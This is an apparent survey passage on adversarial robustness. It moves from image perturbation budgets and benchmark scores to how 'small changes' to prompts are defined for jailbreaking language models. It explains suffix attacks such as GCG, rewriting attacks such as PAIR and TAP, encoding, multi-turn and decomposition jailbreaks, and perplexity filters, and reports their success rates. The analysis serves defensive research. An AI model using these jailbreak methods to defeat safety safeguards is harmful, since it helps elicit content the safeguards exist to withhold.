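Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested more kinds of change and found more transfer than the results so far, which suggest that robustness to small changes hardly transfers at all. They adversarially trained 48 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and tested them with eight attacks. They used six of these to test robustness to unseen attacks: changes with a bounded ℓ1 norm (the sum of all absolute pixel changes), elastic warping, changes to the compressed JPEG form of a picture, and optimized versions of fog, snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise.

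Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so plain accuracies would be difficult to compare. Kang and colleagues therefore divide by what the best specialized training achieves. For an attack A at six sizes,

score(A) = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies under A) / (sum of the best accuracies from training against A itself).

A score of 50 means the network keeps half as much accuracy as networks trained for that attack. The last column of this table is the average over the six unseen attacks. The budgets are on the paper's own scale.

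| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Score, ℓ∞ attack | Average score, unseen attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together, ε = 16 and 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Training against small pixel changes also made networks more robust to other image changes. The best ℓ2-trained network scored 50.7, compared with 14.0 for the undefended one, and ℓ2 training improved results on every unseen attack except fog. That was still well below networks trained against each specific attack, which scored above 80 and often above 90. Training on both norms at once took twice the computation and barely improved the results.

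In the ℓ∞ rows, the score under the ℓ∞ attack rose by 16 points as ε increased from 4 to 32, but the average on unseen attacks fell by more than 10. A researcher who measured only ℓ∞ robustness would have taken this for progress. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image edits rather than adversarial examples, raised a standard network's average on unseen attacks from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing its accuracy on unaltered pictures.

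"Unseen" can mean two things in this research. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines an unforeseen attacker as one who can do everything the training assumed and more. Such an attacker always does at least as much damage as the assumed one, because it has all the same options, which is the argument Carlini and colleagues also rely on. Kang and colleagues' fog attack is unseen in another sense, since it can't reproduce most small pixel changes. It may do more or less damage than the attack used in training, so only an experiment could show how their networks would do against it.

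Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to make the training itself broader. They replaced the pixel norm with a distance called LPIPS, which feeds both pictures through a neural network and compares the activations in its layers:

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂,

where φ(x) is the list of all those activations, suitably scaled. Two pictures can differ in nearly every pixel and still be close under this distance. In a study with human judges, it tracked how noticeable people found seven kinds of change. Perceptual adversarial training then works like ordinary adversarial training, except that the budget limits LPIPS.

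Networks were tested on the 100-class subset against ℓ∞, ℓ2, JPEG, spatial warping and recoloring attacks. An image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five. Accuracy was 32.5% with perceptual training, 12.3% with ℓ2 training and 0.5% with ℓ∞ training. Perceptual training did best even though it had used none of the five attacks, while the other two methods had each used one.

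This scoring also explains part of the difference from the results of Kang and colleagues, whose ℓ2-trained networks looked respectable. A network's average score rises with every attack it resists, but an attacker who can choose among five attacks needs only one that works. The combined score better reflects that situation.

Even the perceptual budget keeps the attacker near a starting picture. It excludes pictures made from scratch and conspicuous stickers, which change a picture's appearance but not what it shows. Robustness within this budget is also far from solved. The strongest attack that Laidlaw and colleagues built for it cut the accuracy of the most robust classifier they studied to 2.4%.

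### When the answer should have changed

A better distance may give broader robustness, but Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that finding a perfect one would be as hard as solving the whole classification task. A distance is perfect if every picture is closer to all pictures with the same label than to any picture with a different label. With such a distance and one labeled example of each class, anyone could classify every picture correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

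When the distance measure is imperfect, no budget can cover every change that preserves the label without also covering some that alter it. Suppose a change of size 0.3 can turn a handwritten 3 into a clear 5, while thickening the pen strokes leaves it a 3 but is a change of size 0.5. A budget of 0.2 does not cover the thicker strokes, and a budget of 0.5 covers them but also requires the network to label the 5 as a 3. Tramèr and colleagues call the second failure excessive invariance, meaning that the network keeps its answer when the true label has changed.

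To find such pictures on MNIST, the researchers took a test digit and found the training digit of another class that matched it most closely after small rotations and shifts. They then changed the test digit to look more like that match, within the budget. They made 100 pictures this way for each setting, and one of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labeled the results, and a picture counted as a success if at least 70% of its labelers agreed on a new digit.

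| Change | Share with a new label |
| --- | --- |
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels on average, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The usual MNIST budget of 0.3 is already large enough to change one digit into another. One defense was proven to be at least 87% accurate on test digits under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated pictures at that budget, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-made pictures, its answers matched people's labels 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would.

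The proof is again correct in guaranteeing that the network gives the original label throughout the ball, but that label is wrong for some pictures in the ball. Ghiasi and colleagues had to look outside the certified ball around the original picture to find their errors, whereas these errors are inside it. A larger certified radius would make such errors more common.

More robust networks generally did worse on this test. Among the automatically generated images at ε = 0.3 to which people gave a new label, an undefended network agreed with people on 33%, and a network adversarially trained at that budget agreed on none. This set of images was small, but networks trained at a range of budgets showed the same trend, and even those trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than the undefended network. Adding rotations and shifts to the training made networks agree with people more often, though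 those trained with large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

A network can be trained to ignore such changes without losing accuracy on the test set because MNIST digits are centered and straightened, so the dataset contains hardly any of the in-between shapes that would expose the mistake. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks had become robust to perturbations this large. They expect the same problem on other datasets once robustness improves, and they cite work in which an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 makes a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. Bartoldson and colleagues' study suggests that some changes within the more usual limit of 8/255 already alter what a CIFAR-10 picture shows.

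### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Most of these experiments are from 2017 to 2020, and norm-bounded robustness has improved since. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced the leaderboard that many researchers use to compare networks. It runs the AutoAttack suite on submitted networks under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets and tests common corruptions. The original version had no category for optimized rotations, recoloring or generated pictures.

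On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under attack rose from 46% (Mądry and colleagues, 2017) to 74% (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024), though the two tests used different attacks. Small networks trained with little compute now reach the older level. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% under AutoAttack for the small, standard ResNet-18 network, about half a percentage point more than the best earlier method that used similar compute.

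Accuracy falls quickly as the budget grows. For another small network, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives these results under AutoAttack with standard adversarial training:

| Budget (ℓ∞) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8/255 | 46.95% | 23.78% |
| 12/255 | 33.30% | 15.61% |
| 16/255 | 22.29% | 10.93% |
| 32/255 | 11.48% | 4.13% |

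CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a network that always gave the same answer would score 10%, barely less than this network scores at 32/255. A perfect score may not be desirable at that budget anyway, since Tramèr and colleagues list 32/255 among the budgets large enough to change which class a CIFAR-10 picture belongs to.

Robust networks are also still less accurate than undefended ones on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (2026), which adds undefended networks to the RobustBench comparison, finds that the newest robust networks have narrowed this gap but that it is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100. Training for robustness to several norms at once seems to reduce this accuracy further. In *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), a network trained for ℓ1 robustness labels 87% of unattacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, while one with the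 same architecture trained for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 together labels 82%.

Progress on unseen attacks is harder to judge. The scores from Kang and colleagues and from Laidlaw and colleagues are too old to be a good guide to today's best networks. The 2025 study by Fazlija and colleagues is newer, but its evidence is indirect. Its ℓ∞-trained target network resisted some of the six attacks far better than others, but without an undefended network for comparison, it is unclear how much the training helped. The training clearly gave little protection against the color changes of Natural Color Fool.

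## What is a small change to a prompt?

Text changes in whole steps, so an attacker cannot make a word 1% different the way they can make a pixel 1% brighter. *Fall of Giants* (2021) points out that adding an integer to a word ("dog" + 1) is meaningless, and that "I hate you" and "I ate you" differ by a single letter. One step can also reverse what a sentence means. Researchers have tried several measures of "small" for text, and each allows a different set of prompts.

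Definitions of robustness usually leave this choice open. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, scores a system that makes a decision h(x) about each prompt x as

R(h) = average over x of [1 − max over x′ in B(x) of 𝟙{h(x′) ≠ h(x)}],

where B(x) is the set of prompts close to x, and 𝟙 is 1 if the decision changes and 0 if it doesn't. A prompt adds to the score only if every prompt in B(x) gets the same decision. Maloyan allows B(x) to come from a count of changed positions, a count of edits or a distance in meaning.

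The single request "Explain how to pick the lock on my neighbour's front door" is enough to compare the measures. Suppose the developer wants a chat model to refuse it, and that each of its 11 words is one token.

### Counting changed words

The Hamming distance between two token sequences of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. It is the text version of the ℓ0 norm. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the size of GPT-2's, the number of prompts at distance exactly k from the request is C(11, k) × 50,256ᵏ:

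- One substitution: 11 × 50,256 = 552,816 prompts.
- Two substitutions: 55 × 50,256² ≈ 1.4 × 10¹¹ prompts.

At a million prompts a second, a computer could go through all of these in about a day and a half. Two substitutions is also close to the limit of current proofs. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies a detector of harmful requests built on GPT-4o to an average radius of 2.02 (a later section explains how).

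Most of these prompts are gibberish, but some are sensible requests that should get a different answer. For example, replacing "pick" with "paint" produces a prompt at distance one from the original that asks a harmless question about decorating. By Maloyan's definition, a model that refuses the original and helps with the painting is not robust on this prompt, even though both responses are correct.

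The measure can also put prompts with the same intent far apart. "Tell me how two bits of wire could open his door" also has 11 words, and it asks for much the same thing as the original, as long as it is clear whose door is meant. The two prompts match only in the last position, so the distance between them is 10. A budget of 10 would include the new prompt, but it would also include every other 11-word string that has at least one word in the same place as the original. There are about 10⁴⁸ of those, including any ten words followed by "door", and in practice no useful decision could stay the same for all of them.

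Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Unlike Hamming distance, it can compare prompts of different lengths. One edit can produce about 1.16 million different prompts, roughly twice as many as one substitution. The table does not account for capital letters.

| Changed prompt | Hamming distance | Edit distance | Same intent? |
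| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "paint" for "pick" | 1 | 1 | no |
| "Please" added at the front | undefined | 1 | yes |
| 20 tokens added at the end | undefined | 20 | depends on the tokens |
| "Tell me how two bits of wire could open his door" | 10 | 10 | yes |

Edit distance handles the polite version better, but it still places the painting question next to the original and the paraphrase far away.

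Counting characters instead of words gives yet another set of small changes. "P1ck" and "lick" are each one edit from "pick", but most readers will understand "p1ck", while "lick" just makes the request odd. In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) argued that character-level attacks are more realistic than paraphrases in settings such as social media. They collected nine kinds, including visual and phonetic ones, and found that RoBERTa, then a standard language model, failed on them. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) altered how a computer encodes the text, so that the prompt looks identical to the original on screen but the model receives a different input.

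Adding even an ordinary space can change how the tokenizer splits a string into tokens. Chen, Wei and colleagues measured the effect with a suffix attack on Llama-3-8B behind a filter for unnatural text. The attack succeeded on 88.0% of prompts when they ensured that the model received exactly the tokens the search had found, and on 9.3% when they didn't. A budget in tokens therefore depends on the tokenizer and can't be converted directly from a budget in characters.

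### A suffix of limited length

Appending 20 tokens to a request, each chosen from a vocabulary of 50,257, gives 50,257²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible suffixes. Checking them all at a million per second would take more than 10⁸⁰ years.

Unlike a Hamming budget, this set keeps the harmful request word for word, but 20 tokens are enough to add a whole sentence that changes the prompt's meaning. Chen, Wei and colleagues give the example of adding an instruction to refuse and explain why the request is dangerous. This turns the lock question into a request for a warning, so a detector that lets it through has not obviously made a mistake. They conclude that nobody should expect a detector to keep the same decision for every suffix of this length.

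The set also excludes every change to the request itself. Replacing "front" with "back" is a single substitution that no suffix can make, while adding a 20-token suffix far exceeds an edit budget of two. A guarantee for one set therefore provides little assurance for the other, even though the attacker "only changes some tokens" in both cases.

### Synonyms

Another approach lets the attacker change many words, but only to words with similar meanings. The request has six content words ("explain", "pick", "lock", "neighbour's", "front" and "door"). If each had ten permitted synonyms, there would be 11⁶, or about 1.8 million, possible prompts, including ones with all six words changed. This set is far smaller than the two-substitution set, and most of its prompts should keep the original intent.

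Replacing a word with a synonym doesn't always preserve a request's meaning, because a word can have several senses. "Choose" is a synonym of "pick", but "Explain how to choose the lock on my neighbour's front door" is a question about buying a lock. Synonym swaps also can't produce the paraphrase with the wire, which has a different sentence structure and mentions a tool that the original doesn't. Synonym lists therefore still include some harmless requests and exclude many harmful ones.

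### Distance between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a word or a sentence, with the aim that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common way to compare two embeddings u and v is their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A threshold of 0.98 allows an angle of about 11 degrees, and a threshold of 0.5 allows 60.

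For whole sentences, the allowed set is every text, of any length and wording, whose embedding is close enough to the original's. Depending on the network, this measure could get the example right by putting the paraphrase near the original and the painting question further away. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) note in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network widely used for this purpose, has a correlation of 0.782 on a standard test of sentence similarity, where 1 would be perfect. A newer network reached 0.865.

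A likely source of error is text that uses nearly the same words to mean the opposite. "Explain how to stop someone picking the lock on my neighbour's front door" asks for home-security advice, but it shares most of its words with the original. *Generating Content-Preserving and Semantics-Flipping Adversarial Text* (2022) studies attacks in which the meaning flips but the model's prediction stays the same. A network that measures meaning can also miss the change. An attacker can search for such mistakes on purpose, and *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) treats the similarity constraints themselves as a target.

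Better networks would reduce these errors, but Tramèr and colleagues' argument about images seems to apply here too. A distance that always separated harmful requests from harmless ones would already solve the detection problem. A better network also wouldn't help when someone puts the lock question into a long story. The prompt is then mostly about something else, so its embedding may rightly be far from the original's, even though the attacker still wants the same answer.

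(Some defenses add noise directly to the embeddings inside a chat model during training. That is a different use of the word "distance", since the altered lists of numbers need not correspond to any text.)

### Checking the measures against people

Before chatbots, researchers mostly tested these measures on text classifiers, such as those that decide whether a film review is positive. TextFooler, the attack from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), ranks the words of a review by importance and swaps them for near-synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. GeneticAttack, a slightly older method, chooses the swaps with a genetic algorithm. Both attacks are meant to preserve the review's meaning.

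Morris and colleagues tested whether two attacks on text classifiers, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, preserve the meaning of the text they change. Earlier studies had often asked people whether the original and changed texts were similar, and people may say yes because only a few words differ. Morris and colleagues instead asked people how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, and set 4 ("agree") as the pass mark. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one case, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its verdict from positive to negative, which seems correct for the new wording.

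The changes were also noticeable. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. People shown single sentences from TextFooler mixed with real ones told them apart 69.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

The researchers then built TFAdjusted, which searches in the same way as TextFooler but under stricter rules. A word and its replacement must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, up from 0.5 in TextFooler, and the original and altered sentences must have a similarity of at least 0.98. The researchers used human ratings to choose these thresholds, and they also added the grammar checker. In each case, they attacked BERT, a language model they had trained further for the task.

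| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (sentences from film reviews) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
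| MNLI (same task, more varied text) | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The attack's success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. The rule about swapped words caused most of the drop. Without it, the success rate rose back to between 53% and 87%, whereas removing the grammar checker added less than two points.

TextFooler had looked like the stronger attack because it allowed looser synonyms. In a separate comparison, Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same rules. The genetic algorithm succeeded slightly more often, at 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose rules and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones, though it needed at least 40 times as many queries.

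The low rates under strict rules apply only to synonym swaps. Morris and colleagues left open how BERT would do against full paraphrases that really preserve the meaning.

### Does an attack on text have to go unnoticed?

Much of this work borrowed from vision the idea that people should not notice the attack. A 2019 survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, asked for changes that are "unperceivable" and keep the grammar and meaning intact. Morris and colleagues objected that two different texts are always distinguishable to some degree. Building on Gilmer and colleagues' analysis of attackers, they proposed four constraints that an attack may need to meet: the same meaning, correct grammar, a limited number of edits, and no sign of tampering.

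Which constraints apply depends on the situation. A student who wants to get a plagiarized essay past a checker has to keep its grammar correct. A pirated book, like the pirated boxing match, only has to stay usable, so the changes can be obvious.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, complained that most papers claimed to be about security but tested tasks such as sentiment analysis and added requirements that real attackers don't have. Someone trying to get abuse past a filter wants the target to understand the message but doesn't care if it looks strange. One of their sample messages ends with "!!!peace peace peace", which any reader would notice. They argued that their real-world style of attack is easier to carry out than the academic kind and preserves the message better.

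Their argument doesn't cover every attacker. A fake product review has to get past a filter and then convince shoppers, so it can't look machine-garbled. But someone who jailbreaks a chat model writes the prompt and reads the reply, and usually has no other human to deceive, so the prompt needs neither a short edit distance nor a natural appearance. It may still have to get past software that screens for strange text, which is a practical reason to limit its strangeness.

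### Limiting how unusual a prompt may be

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, turned this into a threat model. Their rule tests only whether neighboring tokens in the submitted text plausibly occur together, without comparing the text to a starting prompt.

They counted pairs of adjacent tokens, called bigrams, in a collection of one trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. The estimated probability that token b follows token a is the count of the pair "a b" divided by the count of a, after adding one to the pair counts so that unseen pairs don't get a probability of zero. For any eight tokens in a row, there are seven such probabilities, and the perplexity is

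PPL = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p₇)^(1/7).

A higher value means rarer pairs. A prompt is allowed if every window of eight tokens has a value below 38,276, a condition that 99.9% of natural text meets.

Because the formula averages over a window, a prompt can contain some very odd pairs and still pass. If ordinary pairs have a probability of 1 in 100 and odd ones 1 in 10 million, a window with three odd pairs has a perplexity of about 13,900 and passes. A window with four has a perplexity of about 72,000 and fails.

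This rule should allow the lock question, the painting question and the paraphrase with the wire, since all three are ordinary English. It excludes the near-random token strings that make up most of the 10⁹⁴ suffixes. It does not limit how far someone can rewrite a request in normal prose, or require the rewrite to keep the same intent.

Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten open models with 300 harmful requests. They adapted each attack to the rule, for example by restricting GCG to replacement tokens that would pass it. A language model judged the replies, and it agreed with human labels 92% of the time in a separate check.

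| Attack | What it changes | Average success, original attack without the limit | Average success, adapted attack within the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRS | a suffix, found by random search, inside a fixed template | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | a suffix | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | text placed before the request | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | the whole request, which another language model rewrites | 13% | 13% |
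| BEAST | a suffix, built up token by token | 10% | 10% |

The rule blocked nearly all of the original PRS and GCG prompts, so without adaptation the more fluent methods would have ranked first. After adaptation, PRS and GCG, which both search over tokens, beat the methods designed to write natural text.

This ranking is weaker evidence about token edits and rewriting in general. PRS wraps the request in a prewritten template, so some of its success may come from the template rather than the suffix. PAIR used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, for rewriting, and a stronger model might do much better. The target models were also small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and results varied widely among them. Adapted PRS succeeded 45% of the time on Gemma-7b and 96% on Llama3.1-8b.

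A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also more ordinary text. When the threshold was set so that 95% of natural text passes, PRS reached a success rate of only about 25% on Llama2-7b, compared with 63% at the usual threshold. Boreiko and colleagues also tried measuring perplexity with the target model itself instead of bigram counts. On 50 requests to Llama2-7b, PRS succeeded 62% of the time with either measure, but it needed about 4.5 times as much computation with the model's own perplexity. They argue that the extra computation could make a model look safer to researchers with limited computing power without making it any harder to break in principle.

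Whether a prompt is unusual also depends on the text used to compute the counts, which was mostly English. The filter rejected one of the 300 requests in English. After translation, it rejected 69% in Finnish, 38% in French and 29% in German, but none in Chinese or Korean. The permitted set therefore often excludes natural requests in Finnish, even though it can include English prompts with a few nonsensical word pairs.

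## Does the split between token edits and free rewriting match the split in vision?

The two splits match on one side only. Free-form rewriting resembles an unrestricted image attack fairly closely, because the attacker can discard the starting input and keep only a goal. Token edits resemble norm-bounded attacks less closely. Both make limited changes to a given input, but researchers set the limits for different reasons, and a limit on added tokens doesn't guarantee that the right answer stays the same.

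The table compares the two kinds of image attack with free-form rewriting and with suffix attacks, the best-known token edits. The sizes are for 224-by-224-pixel color images and 20-token suffixes.

| Feature | Norm-bounded image attack | Unrestricted image attack | Suffix attack | Free-form rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting input | a labeled test picture | optional | a harmful request, kept word for word | none needed, only a goal |
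| Reason for the limit | keeps the old label correct | no size limit | makes the suffix reusable and the search manageable | no size limit |
| Source of the correct answer | label of the starting picture | people who look at the result | the request, which the model should refuse | the developer's rules about replies |
| Number of possible inputs | about 228,600 digits long at 16/255 | about 362,500 digits long | 95 digits long | all text that fits into the model's input |
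| Use of gradients | direct guide for every pixel | depends on how the attacker makes the picture | rough guide to promising tokens | usually none |
| Test of success | the model gives a wrong label | people agree on a label and the model gives another | a judge decides whether the reply complies | a judge decides whether the reply meets the original goal |

### The limit and the correct answer

Someone who jailbreaks a chat model chooses both the request and its wording, whereas the attacker in the usual vision test has to work from a given picture. Zou and colleagues did not change the request because they were searching for a single suffix that would work after any instruction, but a real user could add a suffix and reword the request too.

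A limit on the suffix doesn't keep the correct answer fixed the way the perturbation budget keeps the label fixed in vision, so Zou and colleagues had to address this in GCG's objective. If the search rewarded any reply that began with "Sure", it might find a suffix that amounts to "Never mind, tell me a joke". The model would say "Sure" and tell a joke, which is a good answer to the new prompt. To avoid this, they rewarded an opening that also repeats the request.

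### Size and gradients

Norm-bounded attackers don't necessarily have fewer inputs to choose from. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) compares pictures and text as inputs to MiniGPT-4, an open model that accepts both. A picture takes up as much of the model's input as 32 tokens of text. There are more than 10³⁶²⁰⁰⁰ possible pictures, while 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form at most 10¹²⁸ texts.

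A budget barely narrows this gap. At 16/255, each color value can still take up to 33 settings, so the number of possible images has the 228,600 digits shown in the table. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a text would need roughly 48,600 tokens to have as many possible versions. But nearly all the images within the budget look like the original with some noise, whereas someone can ask for almost anything in even 32 tokens of text.

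Gradients work well on pictures because a pixel can move slightly in whichever direction raises the loss. With text, the attacker has to swap one token for another, and a gradient poorly predicts the effect of such a large change. GCG uses gradients only to shortlist swaps, then runs the model on a random sample from the shortlist and keeps the swap that works best. Qi and colleagues compared an older text search of this kind with their picture attack, and the text search took about 12 times as much computation for the same objective and number of steps.

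Carlini, Nasr and colleagues also found a large gap in success between text and image attacks. They gave two text optimizers up to 30 tokens to make Vicuna produce a particular toxic phrase, and neither succeeded more than 8% of the time. Their image attacks on MiniGPT-4, which connects an image encoder to Vicuna, succeeded every time. Vicuna probably seemed robust to text attacks because the optimizers searched poorly, since GCG elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviors from it, though success was measured differently.

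Rando and colleagues describe token search for jailbreaks as close to random search. This fits the comparison by Boreiko and colleagues, in which random search beat GCG, though with the help of a template. Rando and colleagues also note that automated attacks outperformed people against image classifiers, while the best jailbreaks often came from human experts. Their evidence is a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, so this difference may not hold for today's stronger attacker models.

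### Deciding whether an attack worked

For an image classifier, the search and the final test measure nearly the same thing, because a high enough loss on the correct label means a wrong answer. A suffix search needs a stand-in for success. GCG minimizes

loss = −log Pr[target opening | request, suffix],

where the probability of the opening is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If an opening has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the product is 0.09 and the loss is about 2.4. A low loss means that the reply will probably begin as the attacker wants, but the rest of the reply can still be useless.

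Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, provide some evidence on how closely this loss tracks success. They ran GCG for 150 steps against a version of Llama-3-8B that can answer from an early layer instead of using all 32. The search reached a lower loss at deeper layers, and success on 50 harmful requests rose from 4% at layer 15 to 28% at full depth. Lower loss therefore went with more success, but the attack still failed on most requests at full depth, where the loss was lowest.

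Another language model usually judges whether an attack succeeded, and its verdicts can be unreliable. In *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 attacks on 11 models and scored the replies with three automated judges. One judge gave different verdicts on identical replies depending on which description of the forbidden behavior it received. This matters most for rewriting, because the final prompt may look nothing like the original request. A judge that sees only a harmless-looking story and a reply to it could easily miss that the reply serves the attacker's goal.

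A defender can also exploit the judge. An earlier version of *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando et al., 2025) describes a defense that runs the same judge internally and blocks every reply it flags, which would give it a perfect score by definition. An image classifier can't do this because it has no access to the test labels.

### A suffix is more like a sticker than faint noise

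An image patch is a small region that the attacker may fill with anything, such as a sticker on a road sign. The rest of the picture stays as it was. The difference from a pixel budget is clear when the rules are side by side:

- ℓ∞ budget: |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every position i.
- Patch: x′ᵢ = xᵢ at every position outside a chosen region, and x′ᵢ can be anything inside it.
- Suffix: P′ = (q, s₁, …, s_K), where q is the unchanged request and each sⱼ can be any token.

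A norm bound lets an attacker change the whole image slightly, while a patch or suffix attacker can make any change within one part of the input. Giving a suffix attacker more tokens is therefore like giving a patch attacker a larger sticker. Suffix attacks have no setting that makes each added token less noticeable, as a tighter norm bound does for pixel changes.

A universal suffix can also be reused across many requests, as a patch can be across many pictures, whereas faint noise computed for one photograph usually works only on that photograph. Zou and colleagues started their search with one request and added the next only when the current suffix worked on all the requests so far. They also optimized over several open models at once, hoping the suffix would work on models they couldn't inspect.

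Models can usually still do the task in a prompt with a suffix added, much as people can still recognize a road sign with a sticker on it. Najmuldeen and Mousavi appended their strongest suffixes to the questions in six multiple-choice tests. The full Llama-3-8B lost at most 2.5 percentage points on any test. Llama-2-7B lost less than 5 points on five of the tests, but dropped from 73.9% to 57.2% on the sixth, a set of easy science questions.

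A suffix is not exactly like a sticker, because it doesn't cover any of the original input. It is closer to a strip of paper glued below a photograph. Stickers and suffixes can also both add content that changes the correct answer. For example, a sticker might show a different road sign, and a limit on its area doesn't prevent this.

### Rewriting and the attacks in between

PAIR, the rewriting attack in the comparison by Boreiko and colleagues, revises a prompt based on the target's replies. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) tries several revisions at once and drops the unpromising ones. Both keep the goal but can change every word. Of the five action spaces described by Gilmer and colleagues, this most closely matches content-constrained input, which also covers spam and malware.

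| Attack family | What stays the same | What the attacker varies | Nearest counterpart in vision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synonym swaps | sentence structure and rough meaning | some of the words | content-preserving perturbation |
| Suffix optimization (GCG) | the request | tokens after it | patch |
| Genetic search | the request or only the goal | surrounding text or the whole prompt | patch or content-constrained input |
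| Encoding or translation | the content, once decoded | every character | content-preserving perturbation |
| Rewriting by an attacker model (PAIR, TAP) | the goal | the whole prompt | content-constrained input |
| Multi-turn attack | the goal | several messages, each written after the last reply | none |
| Decomposition | the goal | a set of harmless-looking questions | none |

Even PAIR and TAP match spam only loosely. Spam has to contain the advertisement because the recipient reads the message itself. A jailbreak prompt needn't state its goal plainly, because the jailbreaker wants the content in the model's reply. The constraint is that the reply must serve the goal, so it applies only after the model has answered.

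Gilmer and colleagues also borrow a distinction from earlier work on spam, between a spammer who wants to get any advertisement through a filter and one who wants to get a particular message through. They describe a "content troll" who will upload any objectionable picture that a social network fails to block. A chat user who wants a screenshot of the model being offensive has a similarly easy task, since any offensive reply will do, while someone who needs correct instructions for one specific thing has a harder task.

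Genetic search appears in two places because it is a search method and doesn't determine what the attacker may submit. It keeps a collection of texts, combines parts of the more successful ones and discards the rest. The result is closer to a suffix attack if the texts surround an unchanged request, and is a form of rewriting if they are whole prompts.

Encoding an entire request in another alphabet or code is also hard to classify, because it changes every character, so it isn't a small edit, yet it preserves the request exactly for a reader who can decode it. The pirate's recording of a television screen similarly alters the whole image while preserving what it shows. Hong and colleagues point out that a model may resist a transformed request because it fails to understand it, so a low attack success rate doesn't always mean better safety training. This problem has no obvious equivalent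 in vision.

Multi-turn attacks have no counterpart in the bird-or-bicycle contest, where the model classifies each picture separately. In a conversation, the attacker reads each reply before writing the next message, so the attack is a strategy for responding to the model, and no single input contains all of it. Hong and colleagues distinguish between attacks that spread the intent across messages that each look harmless and attacks that gradually become more explicit. Although a user can't edit the earlier turns of a conversation, with patience they can build up a useful history over several turns.

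Decomposition goes further by splitting a forbidden request into harmless questions and combining the answers. The model may be right to answer each question. This seems to fit a warning from Gilmer and colleagues, who define an attack's success as a labeling error. They warn that this framework may miss something important if an attacker has an easier way to reach the goal without causing such an error.

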